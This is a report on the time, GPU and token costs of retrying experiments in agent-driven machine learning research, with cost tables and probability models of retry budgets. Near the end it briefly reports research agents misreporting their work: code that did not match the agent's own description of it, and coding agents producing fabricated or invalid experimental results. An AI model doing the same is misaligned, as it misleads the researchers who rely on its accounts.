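# The Compute and Time Cost of Retrying Experiments in Automated Machine Learning Research

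## Why is retrying an experiment different from retrying a code edit?

In automated machine learning research, AI agents choose a change to a model or its training, write the code, run the experiment and draw a conclusion. Each agent consists of a large language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, launches its jobs and returns their results. Such agents now handle much of the engineering. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a team of four agents took a small language model that had been through only its first, general stage of training and, in 104 hours, raised it to the average level of the developer's own finished version. Agents have done less well on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents built and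 ran their experiments, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

Much of an agent's skill at programming comes from retrying. When a unit test (a short program that checks one piece of code) fails, the agent changes a line and reruns the test a few seconds later. It can do this a hundred times in an afternoon using very little compute. If a bug spoils a ten-hour training run on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the fix may be the same one-line edit, but testing it takes another ten hours on the same GPUs.

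### The research loop

Most research agents repeat five steps: propose a change, implement it, train the model, evaluate the result, and decide what to do next. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a simple version, in which one agent spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. The agent read its log of past experiments, proposed a single change, edited the code and recorded its reasons. It then submitted one job to a shared cluster and ended its turn. When the job finished, the harness resumed the agent, which read the score from the training log. The agent kept the change if the score beat the best so far and reverted it otherwise. Some loops add a time limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which every experiment runs for a fixed number of minutes, so that no single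 failure can use too much compute.

The language model proposes, implements and decides quickly, while training and evaluation run on GPUs and take much longer. In the campaign that Zhou and colleagues ran, a turn of agent work took a median of 4 seconds, a reinforcement-learning job 1.6 hours, and a full evaluation 26 minutes. An experiment may need many turns to plan and write, but the training job alone lasted as long as about 1,400 turns. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the execution bottleneck. The agent's next version of the code depends on the result of running the current one, and a single run can last up to nine hours on a common benchmark of data-science competitions.

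Some mistakes take little time or compute to find. A syntax check takes milliseconds, and in Safdar and Saadeldin's project the misconfigured jobs exited within seconds of starting and used a negligible share of the compute. The faults that waste the most time and compute are those that appear only late in training or in the final score.

### Three reasons to try again

An attempt is one execution of an experiment, from launch to a result, a crash or a deliberate stop. An agent may retry because the run was broken, the run was sound but the idea did not help, or the result was too noisy to interpret.

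A broken run leaves the idea untested. The program may have crashed, run out of memory or broken a rule of the task. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) points out that some failures come from the training environment, software dependencies or the harness rather than the agent's own code. Retrying a broken run means finding the fault, fixing it and rerunning the same experiment to get the result the first attempt should have produced. This sequence is one detect-and-retry cycle.

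Unlike a crash, a silent error lets the run finish but makes its result wrong. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes repair exercises on such faults, including a pass through the training data that ends without processing any data, and a training run that leaves one of its penalty terms out of the total it reports. The program's exit status doesn't distinguish such a run from a good one, so the agent can mistake the wrong result for evidence about the idea.

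When an experiment runs correctly but the idea doesn't help, there is nothing to repair. Running the same code again would most likely give the same result and take just as much compute and time, so a retry means a new proposal. Such failures are common. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,197 trials in which agents tried to improve three public training recipes. Only 45 trials beat the best result so far, while 592 ran properly and did not. The remaining 560 or so mostly crashed, overran a time limit, exceeded a size limit or missed a required accuracy. Only about one in fourteen of the trials with a valid measurement was an improvement, so an agent that wrote flawless code would still have spent most of its attempts on ideas that failed.

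The proportion of failed runs depends heavily on the task's rules. Ning and colleagues' agents worked close to strict limits, whereas only 26 of the 500 jobs in Zhou and colleagues' campaign failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. An agent can also learn from a trial that breaks a limit. One of Ning and colleagues' trials scored well but exceeded the size limit by 2,056 bytes, and a later trial saved the space and became a valid improvement. The later trial's success depended on a record of what had gone wrong. In one comparison, agents without access to the record of earlier trials exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% for agents that could read it.

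Experiment results are also noisy. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples and some of the model's starting values, which are controlled by a number called the seed. The same recipe with another seed gives a somewhat different score. If recipe B beats recipe A by less than the usual spread between seeds, one run of each is not enough to tell which is better. The useful retry is then a replicate, which runs the same experiment with a new seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing recipes as though a second run of the same recipe would return the same score. When the researchers varied the seed, they found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bar reflects.

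*AutoScientists* (2026) uses a rule to decide when to repeat an experiment. The system immediately accepts an improvement larger than 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across runs of the same code, and rejects a result that is no improvement. For anything in between, it runs the experiment again with a new seed and accepts the change only if both runs beat the current best. The second run doubles the compute and time spent on that experiment. This hardly matters when a run takes minutes, but when it takes a day, each repeat uses time that could have gone to a new idea.

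Agents do not often run replicates. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments. In the transcripts they reviewed, the experts with the strongest results measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than it. Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment with another seed. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), however, 3 of the 46 iterations that an agent discarded were deliberate reruns of unchanged code to gauge the noise. Zhou and colleagues' agents scored 23 of their best models again without retraining them, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, so an agent that keeps whatever scored best is partly selecting for luck. Rescoring a model, which took 26 minutes in that campaign, corrects for luck in the evaluation,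 but the agent has to retrain the model to detect luck in the training.

An agent that mistakes one of these events for another will choose the wrong retry. It may drop a good idea because of a silent error or build on a lucky score. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents formed reasonable hypotheses but quickly rejected them after weak, inconclusive tests on small datasets. A later run can correct such a mistake when experiments take little time and compute, but the agent may never return to the idea when they take a lot.

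### GPU-hours, wall-clock time, feedback delay and tokens

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor held for one hour, whether or not it is computing. Idle time counts because a processor waiting for data is still unavailable to anyone else. In Zhou and colleagues' campaign, jobs held the processors for 93% of the available hours, while the processors computed for about 75%. Jaffe and Sherburn count only the time a processor is busy, so 40 hours by their count can correspond to a longer rental.

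Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and end of a run. A ten-hour run on eight GPUs uses 80 GPU-hours and takes ten hours. Two such runs side by side use 160 GPU-hours and still take ten hours.

Feedback delay is the time from launching an experiment to having a result the agent can act on. Zhou and colleagues write it as the sum of two terms,

τ_feedback = τ_execution + τ_evaluation,

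where the first covers preparing the data and training, and the second covers scoring the trained model. Ning and colleagues also count the time a job spends in the queue and the time it takes to log the result. The delay limits how many times an agent can learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. With the median times from Zhou and colleagues' campaign it comes to about two hours, so an agent that waited for each result would get through some 51 rounds in 104 hours. Their agents kept several jobs running at once for this reason.

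Token cost is the price of running the language model itself. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, for the text a model reads and writes. Every turn adds to the bill, including those an agent spends working out why a run failed.

A project can run out of computing time, wall-clock time or tokens first. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed each run 40 hours of computing on an H100 (a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia) and 120 hours of wall-clock time, and ended it when either ran out. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) stopped the agent after 10 hours or 5 million tokens, whichever came first. Tokens can be the tighter limit even where processors are plentiful. *LLMZero* (2026) held one agent to under 700 GPU-hours because its language model cost so much to run. The share of the bill spent on tokens depends heavily on the model. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of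 agents on reproducing published results, it was about 1% for the agent with the cheapest model and about 40% for another. By contrast, the two agents run by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and $3,000 of credit for language-model calls, and both finished with more than half of the credit unspent. One of them submitted its final draft with two hours left, although its own review still recommended rejecting the paper.

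A larger budget can relieve some of these limits by paying for more GPUs or tokens, but it does little for an agent with four days left and an experiment that takes one day to produce a score.

### The multiplicative model

The simplest estimate of a long project's chance of success treats the project as a chain. If it has n stages, and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(success) = pⁿ.

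The chance that all n steps succeed falls quickly as n grows. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives an example in which each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, so all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% per step, the chance drops below one half at 69 steps.

This multiplicative model assumes that the first failure is final, which is false for most work with code. An agent that sees a failed test repairs the code and carries on. When an agent can retry, a stage is lost only if the agent fails to notice the problem, cannot repair it, or lacks the time or compute for another attempt. All three are real risks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on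 it.

The third condition hardly matters when a retry takes seconds. An agent that can recognise a failure and has some chance of fixing it can keep trying until it succeeds, even if p is modest for each attempt. Long experiments limit the number of attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn's allowance of 40 H100-hours would cover four ten-hour runs on a single H100, enough for a first attempt and three retries. If the project needed three different experiments of that length, only one retry would be left for all three. By contrast, a ten-second unit test could run more than 43,000 times within Jaffe and Sherburn's limit of 120 wall-clock hours.

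An agent with a few retries is more likely to succeed than the multiplicative model predicts, but less likely than an agent that can retry until it succeeds. We need to work out how likely a project is to succeed when the agent has only two or three retries and may have to use some of them for replicates or new ideas.

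## How much time and money does one experiment take an AI agent?

The cost of each attempt limits how many times an agent can retry an experiment, but few projects publish that cost. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an audit of well-known agent benchmarks which found that cost was the weakest part of their reporting. A few recent projects kept detailed accounts, and most of them spent several times as much on running experiments as on the language model that planned them. In the two longest campaigns, the agents spent close to 90% of the time waiting.

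### The Athanor campaign

Athanor is the software that Zhou and colleagues built to launch agents' jobs and return the results. Their campaign, published in October 2026, used four copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, each with its own server of eight GPUs. The researchers gave the agents no research advice, only the one-sentence goal of raising a 4-billion-parameter language model's score as high as possible on six tests. The tests covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, following instructions and acting in several steps. The researchers chose a model of this size because agents can train and evaluate it many times within one campaign. In 104 hours the agents launched 500 jobs and requested 255 full evaluations, and the score rose from 16.1 to 66.1. The developer's own finished version of the model scored 66.4.

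Jobs occupied the 32 GPUs for 3,086 GPU-hours. At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the median rental price among 41 cloud providers, that comes to about $10,800. The agents' tokens cost $1,074, 9% of the total of about $11,800. The average job cost about $22 in GPU time and $2 in tokens.

Some jobs cost far more than the average. Each agent began with a fine-tuning run of 4.4 to 8.5 hours, in which the model learned from several hundred thousand worked examples. Three of these runs used 51 to 68 GPU-hours each, so repeating one because of a bug would have cost between $180 and $240. Fixing the bug might have taken the agent a few turns of a few seconds each.

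Training took 54% of the available GPU time. Most of that was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Another 17% went to generating answers for the model to learn from later, and 22% to evaluation. At the same rental price, the evaluations cost about $2,500, more than twice as much as the agents' tokens. Jobs and evaluations also spent about 90 GPU-hours starting up, and every retry has to start up again.

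The agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs and were active for about 9%, including the time their commands took to run. They spent only 15 of roughly 416 agent-hours reasoning. Even a language model that answered instantly would have saved less than a tenth of the session time. GPUs were idle waiting for their agents to act for less than 1% of GPU time.

An agent uses no tokens while it waits for a result, because its session pauses until Athanor delivers one. Caching also lowered the cost, because an agent's language model rereads the session's earlier text at every call, and providers charge less for text they have stored from previous calls. Over 8,243 calls, the agents' models read 4.5 billion tokens from this store and added only 29.8 million.

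Research dead ends wasted more than technical failures did. The cloud platform took back three of the four servers during the campaign, which destroyed only 23 GPU-hours of unfinished work, worth about $80. One agent, however, spent about a tenth of its campaign on an idea that failed even though the code worked. It had noticed that all of the team's models were trained on the same dataset, so it trained a new line of models on different data. After ten hours, the new models had stalled at about 55 points while the team's best model was near 62, and the agent dropped them.

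### The last six points

The best score reached about 50 after the agents had spent $1,100, and about 60 after $2,400. They had spent about $10,300 when they first evaluated the model they eventually submitted, so the last six points cost about $8,000. Each point cost roughly $30 up to 50, $130 between 50 and 60, and $1,300 after that.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a narrow search. In the last two days, no step that led to the final model brought in new training data. The agents averaged the weights of their existing models and trained them on the models' own best answers. All of these models came from data the agents had chosen in the first hour, so combining them added little that was new. A team that tried more varied ideas might have gained the same six points with fewer resources, or gained more points. With only one campaign, we cannot tell how much of the slowdown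 comes from the task and how much from these agents.

Late gains were also harder to measure. The first round of training on the model's own answers added about one point, and later rounds changed the score by at most 0.2 points. Even after three evaluations, the standard error of the final model's score was 0.8 points. As improvements shrink, an agent needs more evaluations to tell whether a change helped, so a reliable answer takes more time and money even if training takes no longer.

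### Ten weeks with one job at a time

Safdar and Saadeldin gave their agent much less hardware, usually one GPU and two in the final phase. They ruled out parallel jobs so that they could clearly attribute each result to one change. Over about ten weeks, the agent submitted around 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. About 130 of those jobs ran for at least five minutes.

The median run took 2.5 hours and the longest took about six days. If all 130 runs had lasted 2.5 hours, they would have taken two weeks of continuous computing. Much of the time beyond that went to a few multi-day runs on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Jobs in that phase could use two GPUs at once, so a six-day run could use about 290 GPU-hours, an eighth of the project's total.

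Queueing and training took up about 90% of the ten weeks. The agent usually edited its code in under a minute, then waited for a place on the cluster, and this wait was often the longest part of the cycle. An agent that worked instantly would have finished about one week sooner. During active phases, someone also spent one or two hours a day watching for faults, and the GPU and token bills don't include that time.

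The long experiments also succeeded less often. In the three phases that used small images, between 32% and 38% of the agent's changes improved the model. On ImageNet-1K only 2 of 18 did, so each improvement took nine attempts on average. The larger dataset may not be the only reason, since by then the agent had found the easy improvements and was mostly proposing small variations on one design.

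Cost also determined which results the team checked. The agent's best ImageNet design beat the baseline by 0.26 percentage points after 100 passes through the training data. The team's full 300-pass test would have taken another week on H100s, and the team decided the gain was too small to justify it. The team also could not afford to replicate every accepted change. In the short phases, an agent could have repeated a doubtful run overnight.

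### What share of the bill goes to experiments?

The balance between the two costs is a simple ratio:

experiment cost / token cost = (G × c) / (T × p),

where G is the number of GPU-hours, c the price of one GPU-hour, T the number of tokens and p their average price. In the Athanor campaign the ratio was about 10. Other projects range from about 100 to well below 1.

*MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials science research, is at the high end. Its experiments are simulations that calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics, and 191 of them used about 970 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,400 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The token records are incomplete, but the most expensive single model call cost about $0.006, and the developers estimate that all the calls together cost no more than a few tens of dollars.

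The experiments in *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are much shorter. In one task, agents had 50 experiments to find the best way to train a small language model for 20 minutes on one H100. A campaign of 50 experiments cost $150 to $200 in tokens, or $3 to $4 per experiment. The GPU cost depends on whether idle time is included. The 50 training runs take about 17 GPU-hours, which would cost about $60 at Zhou and colleagues' price. But a campaign typically lasted 40 hours on a machine with four H100s, and renting that machine throughout would cost about $560. Tokens therefore make up about three-quarters of the total cost on a shared cluster, where other people can use the GPUs between jobs, and about one-quarter on a rented machine.

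*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the costs of testing AI systems, covers two benchmarks in which agents must run experiments. MLE-bench consists of 75 data-science competitions, each with 24 hours on an A10, a smaller Nvidia GPU. PaperBench requires agents to replicate 20 research papers from scratch, with 12 hours on an A10 for each. The table lists both benchmarks alongside the other projects.

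| Project | Length of one run | Number of runs | GPU-hours | Experiments' share of GPU and token costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MatHarness* | about 5 GPU-hours (mean) | 191 | about 970 | about 99% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.6 hours (median, reinforcement learning) | 500 | 3,086 | 91% |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | 2.5 hours (median), 6 days (longest) | about 130 | about 2,400 | not reported |
| *RECLAIM* | 4.8 GPU-hours per paper (mean) | 396 | 1,888 | 78% |
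| Hogan and colleagues, language-model task | 20 minutes | 50 | 17 (runs only) or 160 (whole machine) | about 25% or 75% |
| MLE-bench with OpenAI's o1-preview | 24 hours per competition | 75 | 1,800 | about 50% |
| PaperBench with OpenAI's o1 | 12 hours per paper | 20 | 240 | about 4%, before grading |

These shares are only roughly comparable because the projects assume GPU prices between $1.50 and $3.49 an hour and use different processors. For the benchmarks and *RECLAIM*, each run in the table is an agent's whole attempt at a task, which may contain several experiments.

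The ratio depends most obviously on how long the experiments run and how many GPUs they use. An agent may need about the same amount of text to plan a 20-minute run as a 20-hour run, but the second uses 60 times as much GPU time. Larger models therefore raise the ratio.

Token prices matter almost as much. The article on testing costs compares two older models, one priced at $15 per million input tokens and the other at $0.10, so the same input would cost 150 times as much with the first.

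The third influence is how much text the agent reads for each experiment. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a second agent that suggested ideas when the first one got stuck. Each request to the second agent included up to 32,000 tokens of the first agent's history. The average token cost of a run of at most one hour rose from $0.90 to $1.40, but the extra calls took little time compared with training and running the code.

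People cost much more than either agent. Jaffe and Sherburn found that runs with their best-performing model cost about one-thirtieth as much as runs with human experts given the same GPU time allowance. When an agent replaces a highly paid researcher, the total cost falls, and compute may account for most of what remains.

### When compute is not the limit

In PaperBench, 12 hours on an A10 GPU cost about $18, while the tokens for one attempt with o1 cost about $400. An agent could have repeated all of its GPU work several times for less than the price of a second attempt. o1 is old and was expensive for its time, so the split between GPU and token costs would probably be different today.

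*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* gives a clearer case, because its experiments need hardly any computing. A research agent rewrites a program that requests strategies from a second language model for games where players can cooperate or exploit one another. Each evaluation then spends 15 to 30 seconds simulating the games. Across 12 campaigns lasting 62.2 hours in total, the research agent's work took 25.6 hours. Requests to the second model took between 86% and 97% of the remaining time. The simulations therefore took at most about 5 hours, or 8% of the total.

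The research agent also accounted for most of the cost. Each of its iterations used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of context, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for an evaluation. An agent in this position can rerun a simulation whenever a result looks doubtful, until it has used up its token allowance or its time. A cheaper or faster language model would allow more retries.

Hogan and colleagues' language-model task lies between these cases. Four GPUs could finish fifty 20-minute runs in a little over four hours, but a campaign took about 40 hours. The rest of the time went to work such as studying the data, writing code and analysing results. The system's design also limits each experiment to two repair attempts, and adding GPUs would not change that limit.

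Agents can also stop long before their budget runs out. *RECLAIM* granted its agents 10,208 H100-hours in total, based on estimates of what each paper's experiment needed, and they used 18% of it. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allowance. On the papers with the largest allowances, the agents used 6% of the GPU time and reproduced the result in 1 of 48 attempts. The most common mistake was to rebuild a method from its description without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. These agents had GPU time left for another attempt, so a larger allowance would not have helped unless they had also recognised that they needed to try again.

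### How many attempts fit into a day, a week or a month?

For an agent that waits for each result before starting the next experiment, the number of attempts is at most

N = ⌊H / (τ_feedback + a)⌋,

where H is the number of hours available, τ_feedback is the feedback delay, a is the time the agent takes to interpret one result and prepare the next experiment, and the brackets mean rounding down. The table sets a to zero and assumes that the GPUs are always free, so it gives upper limits.

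| Experiment | Time per attempt | One day | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogan and colleagues' training run | 20 minutes | 72 | 504 | 2,160 |
| Zhou and colleagues' median reinforcement-learning job, with evaluation | about 2 hours | 11 | 82 | 354 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's median run | 2.5 hours | 9 | 67 | 288 |
| Zhou and colleagues' longest first fine-tuning run, with evaluation | about 9 hours | 2 | 18 | 80 |
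| A one-day run | 24 hours | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| Safdar and Saadeldin's longest run | 6 days | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Real projects fall well short of these limits. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent could have completed nine median-length runs a day, but it averaged fewer than two because of queues and runs that lasted several days. A project may also run out of money before it reaches the limits. At Zhou and colleagues' price, running one eight-GPU server continuously for 30 days costs about $20,000.

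Running several jobs at once increases the number of attempts but gives the agent fewer chances to learn from earlier results than running the same jobs one after another. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, while a longer project allows more rounds.

A single experiment may also consist of many training runs. Testing one new model design on The Well, a collection of 16 datasets for machine learning in the physical sciences, requires 80 runs of 12 hours each. Together they take 960 H100-hours, or 40 days on a single GPU, and cost about $2,400. A silent error in the code they share would spoil all 80 runs.

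## How does a limit on retries change the chance that a project succeeds?

The multiplicative model allows one attempt per stage, so a project of n stages, each with success probability p, succeeds with probability pⁿ. Retries raise that chance, and the gain depends mostly on how many attempts the budget covers at the stage that uses the most compute and time. The calculation is simplest if every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and the agent notices every failure. Neither assumption holds well for real agents, and in most measured cases retries help much less than the simple formulas predict.

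### Retries per stage and shared retries

Suppose the agent may make up to R attempts at each stage. It loses a stage only if all R attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^R. The chance that all n stages succeed is therefore

P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)^R)ⁿ.

With ten stages and p = 0.8, a project without retries succeeds 11% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts per stage raises each stage's chance of success to 99.2% and the project's to 92%. This limit reserves 30 attempts, but the agent uses only about 12 on average because most stages succeed on the first attempt.

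A fixed allowance per stage is wasteful, since the agent cannot carry unused attempts to a stage that needs them. Suppose instead that it has B attempts for the whole project and moves to the next stage after each success. The project then succeeds if at least n of the B attempts would succeed:

P(success) = P(Binomial(B, p) ≥ n).

Twelve shared attempts, only two more than the minimum, give a 56% chance. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula that counts the failures before the nth success. If the budget covers up to E failures,

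P(success) = pⁿ × Σ C(n + r − 1, r)(1 − p)^r, summed from r = 0 to E,

where C(n + r − 1, r) is the number of ways to distribute r failures among the n stages. For ten stages and two spare attempts, the sum is 1 + 2 + 2.2 = 5.2, so two spare attempts make success about five times as likely as it is with none.

| Rule, with n = 10 and p = 0.8 | Maximum attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 10 | 0.11 |
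| Two attempts per stage | 20 | 0.66 |
| Three attempts per stage | 30 | 0.92 |
| 12 shared attempts | 12 | 0.56 |
| 15 shared attempts | 15 | 0.94 |
| 20 shared attempts | 20 | 0.999 |

For a ten-stage project, 15 shared attempts give a slightly better chance of success than three attempts per stage, which can use up to 30. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that a fixed total also makes long projects harder, because each stage gets a smaller share. If an agent divides 30 attempts equally, a project with ten stages gets three per stage and succeeds 92% of the time. With fifteen stages, each gets two, and the chance falls to 54%. Sharing the 30 attempts across the fifteen stages would keep the chance above 99%, but it still falls as the number of stages approaches the number of attempts, reaching about 61% with 24 stages.

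*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of calculation on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra got about 4.9% of steps wrong, so the multiplicative model predicted that 45% of chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did. With a check after every four steps, and a repeat of those four if the check failed, 99 of 100 chains succeeded. This raised the number of model calls per chain from 16 to the equivalent of about 25, not counting a program that helped with the checks. There is hardly any reason to limit retries when they add so little computation.

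### One expensive stage

Suppose a project has nine coding stages, which the agent can retry without limit, and one ten-hour training run that succeeds half the time. A 24-hour budget allows two runs. Both fail a quarter of the time, so the project succeeds at most 75% of the time, however good the agent's coding is.

For a stage whose attempts each cost c, a total budget of B sets the ceiling

P(success) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^⌊B/c⌋.

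B and c can be measured in wall-clock hours, GPU-hours or dollars, and c should include evaluation. The other stages can only lower the project's chance of success below this ceiling, by failing or by using part of the budget. The next table shows the ceiling for an agent that has one week and makes one attempt at a time.

| Time per attempt | Attempts in a week | Ceiling at p = 0.1 | Ceiling at p = 0.5 | Ceiling at p = 0.8 |
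|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 18 | 0.85 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1 day | 7 | 0.52 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 2 days | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 6 days | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The number of attempts is a whole number, so a little more time may not help. Extending the 24-hour budget to 29 hours doesn't allow a third ten-hour run, but extending it to 30 hours does, which raises the ceiling to 88%. Shortening each run to eight hours has the same effect without extending the budget. The agent could also prepare more carefully. If that raised p from 0.5 to 0.7, two runs would give a 91% ceiling.

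The average time to success can make a time budget look safer than it is. If each ten-hour run has a 0.5 chance of success, an agent that retries until one works needs two runs on average, or 20 hours. A 24-hour budget allows only two runs, and both would fail in a quarter of such projects.

The value of p also depends on the reason for retrying. After a crash, p is the chance that the repaired run works. If the agent is looking for a better idea, p is the chance that the next idea improves on the best so far, and this chance is often much lower. In the last phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, 2 of 18 changes helped. At that success rate, if every attempt took six days, as the longest run did, a 30-day project would allow five attempts and have about a 45% chance of finding at least one improvement. If the agent needs a replicate to confirm a noisy result, the 24-hour project has time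 to test only one idea, and the ceiling on its chance of success falls from 75% to 50%.

Several expensive stages have to share the retries. With three ten-hour experiments and one retry among them, as under Jaffe and Sherburn's GPU allowance, the shared-budget formula gives a chance of 82% when p = 0.8 but only 31% when p = 0.5. When the stages differ in cost, the project succeeds if

c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … + cₙAₙ ≤ B,

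where Aᵢ is the number of attempts that stage i turns out to need. This has no equally short formula, but a simulation can estimate the chance.

### Wrong results that the agent accepts

The formulas so far assume that the agent notices every failure, even if only at the end of the run. When a silent error passes the agent's checks, the agent accepts the wrong result and stops retrying.

Let a be the probability that an attempt is right and the agent accepts it, and b the probability that an attempt is wrong and the agent accepts it anyway. With up to R attempts, the chance of finishing with a correct result is

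P(correct) = a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^R).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula for a system that generates several answers and picks one at random from those that pass a check. The formula also holds for an agent that stops at the first result it accepts. As R grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance of success rises toward a/(a + b), the share of accepted results that are right, but never exceeds it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed earlier that false acceptances limit the chance of success in this way, whatever the computing budget. They also found that when a wrong answer does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

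If the agent in the earlier ten-hour example accepts every good run but also one in five bad ones, then a = 0.5 and b = 0.1.

| Attempts allowed | Correct result | Wrong result accepted | No result accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

The 24-hour project now has at most a 70% chance of success, which unlimited time would raise only to 83%. Retries also increase the chance that the project ends with a wrong result, from 10% with one attempt to 14% with two. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), if all of an agent's attempts are wrong and a check passes each one with probability f, the chance that at least one passes in m attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^m. With f = 0.05, that chance rises from 5% with one attempt to 14% with three. The paper adds that reliability figures for agents are usually based on a single attempt, so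 they leave this effect out.

In a project with several stages, an accepted error can spoil everything built on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, studied an agent that checks each intermediate result, keeps the first one that passes, and gives up after R rejections. Suppose that at every stage the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and that at most a share α of accepted results is wrong. Then

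P(every stage is correct) ≥ [(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]ⁿ.

The first factor is the chance that some attempt passes, and the second is the chance that the accepted result is correct. More retries raise only the first. The bound equals the chance of success if every stage has these values of ρ and α and the agent never repairs an error it has accepted. In that case, even unlimited retries cannot raise the chance above (1 − α)ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten stages and α = 0.05.

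A finite number of retries can guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ only if α is below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n). For a 90% success rate, this means that less than about 1% of accepted results can be wrong in a ten-stage project, and less than about 0.1% in a hundred-stage one. Liu and colleagues also work through a hypothetical project with 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.0002. With checks this accurate, the project succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limits would allow 1,200.

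A poor check can make an agent look more efficient to someone who counts only finished experiments, because the agent sometimes stops at a bad result. Zhao and colleagues show that an agent that retries until it accepts a result needs 1/(a + b) attempts per stage on average. With a perfect check, the ten-hour run takes two attempts, or 20 hours. The check that passes one bad run in five reduces this to 1.67 attempts, or about 17 hours.

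For n stages, the expected cost of retrying until acceptance is

n(1 + v)/(a + b),

where v is the cost of one check as a fraction of the cost of an attempt. With a perfect check, a + b equals p. A second, independent check lowers the error rate but costs more. In the Athanor campaign, a full evaluation took about 27% as long as a typical reinforcement-learning job. If two checks at that price each passed one bad run in five, and the agent required both to pass, the share of wrong results among accepted ones would fall from 17% to 4%. The cost per accepted result would rise by about 40%.

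That benefit disappears if both checks make the same mistake. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Similarly, running a faulty evaluation program twice on a trained model would probably not reveal the fault.

How often research agents accept wrong results is uncertain, but the available figures are high. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 code repositories produced by research agents. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported metrics for 33 of them, but in eight of those 33 (about 24%), the code did not match what the agent had written about it. Rerunning the code alone would not have caught these mismatches.

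*RECLAIM* breaks down 372 attempts to reproduce published results and shows why these faults are hard to catch. Only 72 attempts succeeded. Of the 300 failures, 68 were obvious because the software did not build, the agent never launched the experiment, or the attempt failed before producing a number. Most of the others required a closer look. The agent ran the wrong experiment in 46 cases and measured the wrong thing in 38, and in 63 it rebuilt the method without checking the result.

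*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases researchers inspected. It also warns that most such figures come from expert reviewers or a single AI judge, and that nobody has checked those verdicts claim by claim against human labels.

### Is a second attempt as good as the first?

The formulas also assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. Several studies gave AI systems repeated attempts at the same tasks, so their results can be compared with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^R. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) used records of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 real software bugs. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compared published scores for several coding agents on the same kind of task. Iyengar studied a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on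 mathematics problems.

| System and source | Attempts | Success on first attempt | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 (Huang) | 4 | 60% | 97% | 70% |
| Verdent (Yang) | 3 | 76% | 99% | 81% |
| USEagent (Yang) | 5 | 33% | 87% | 50% |
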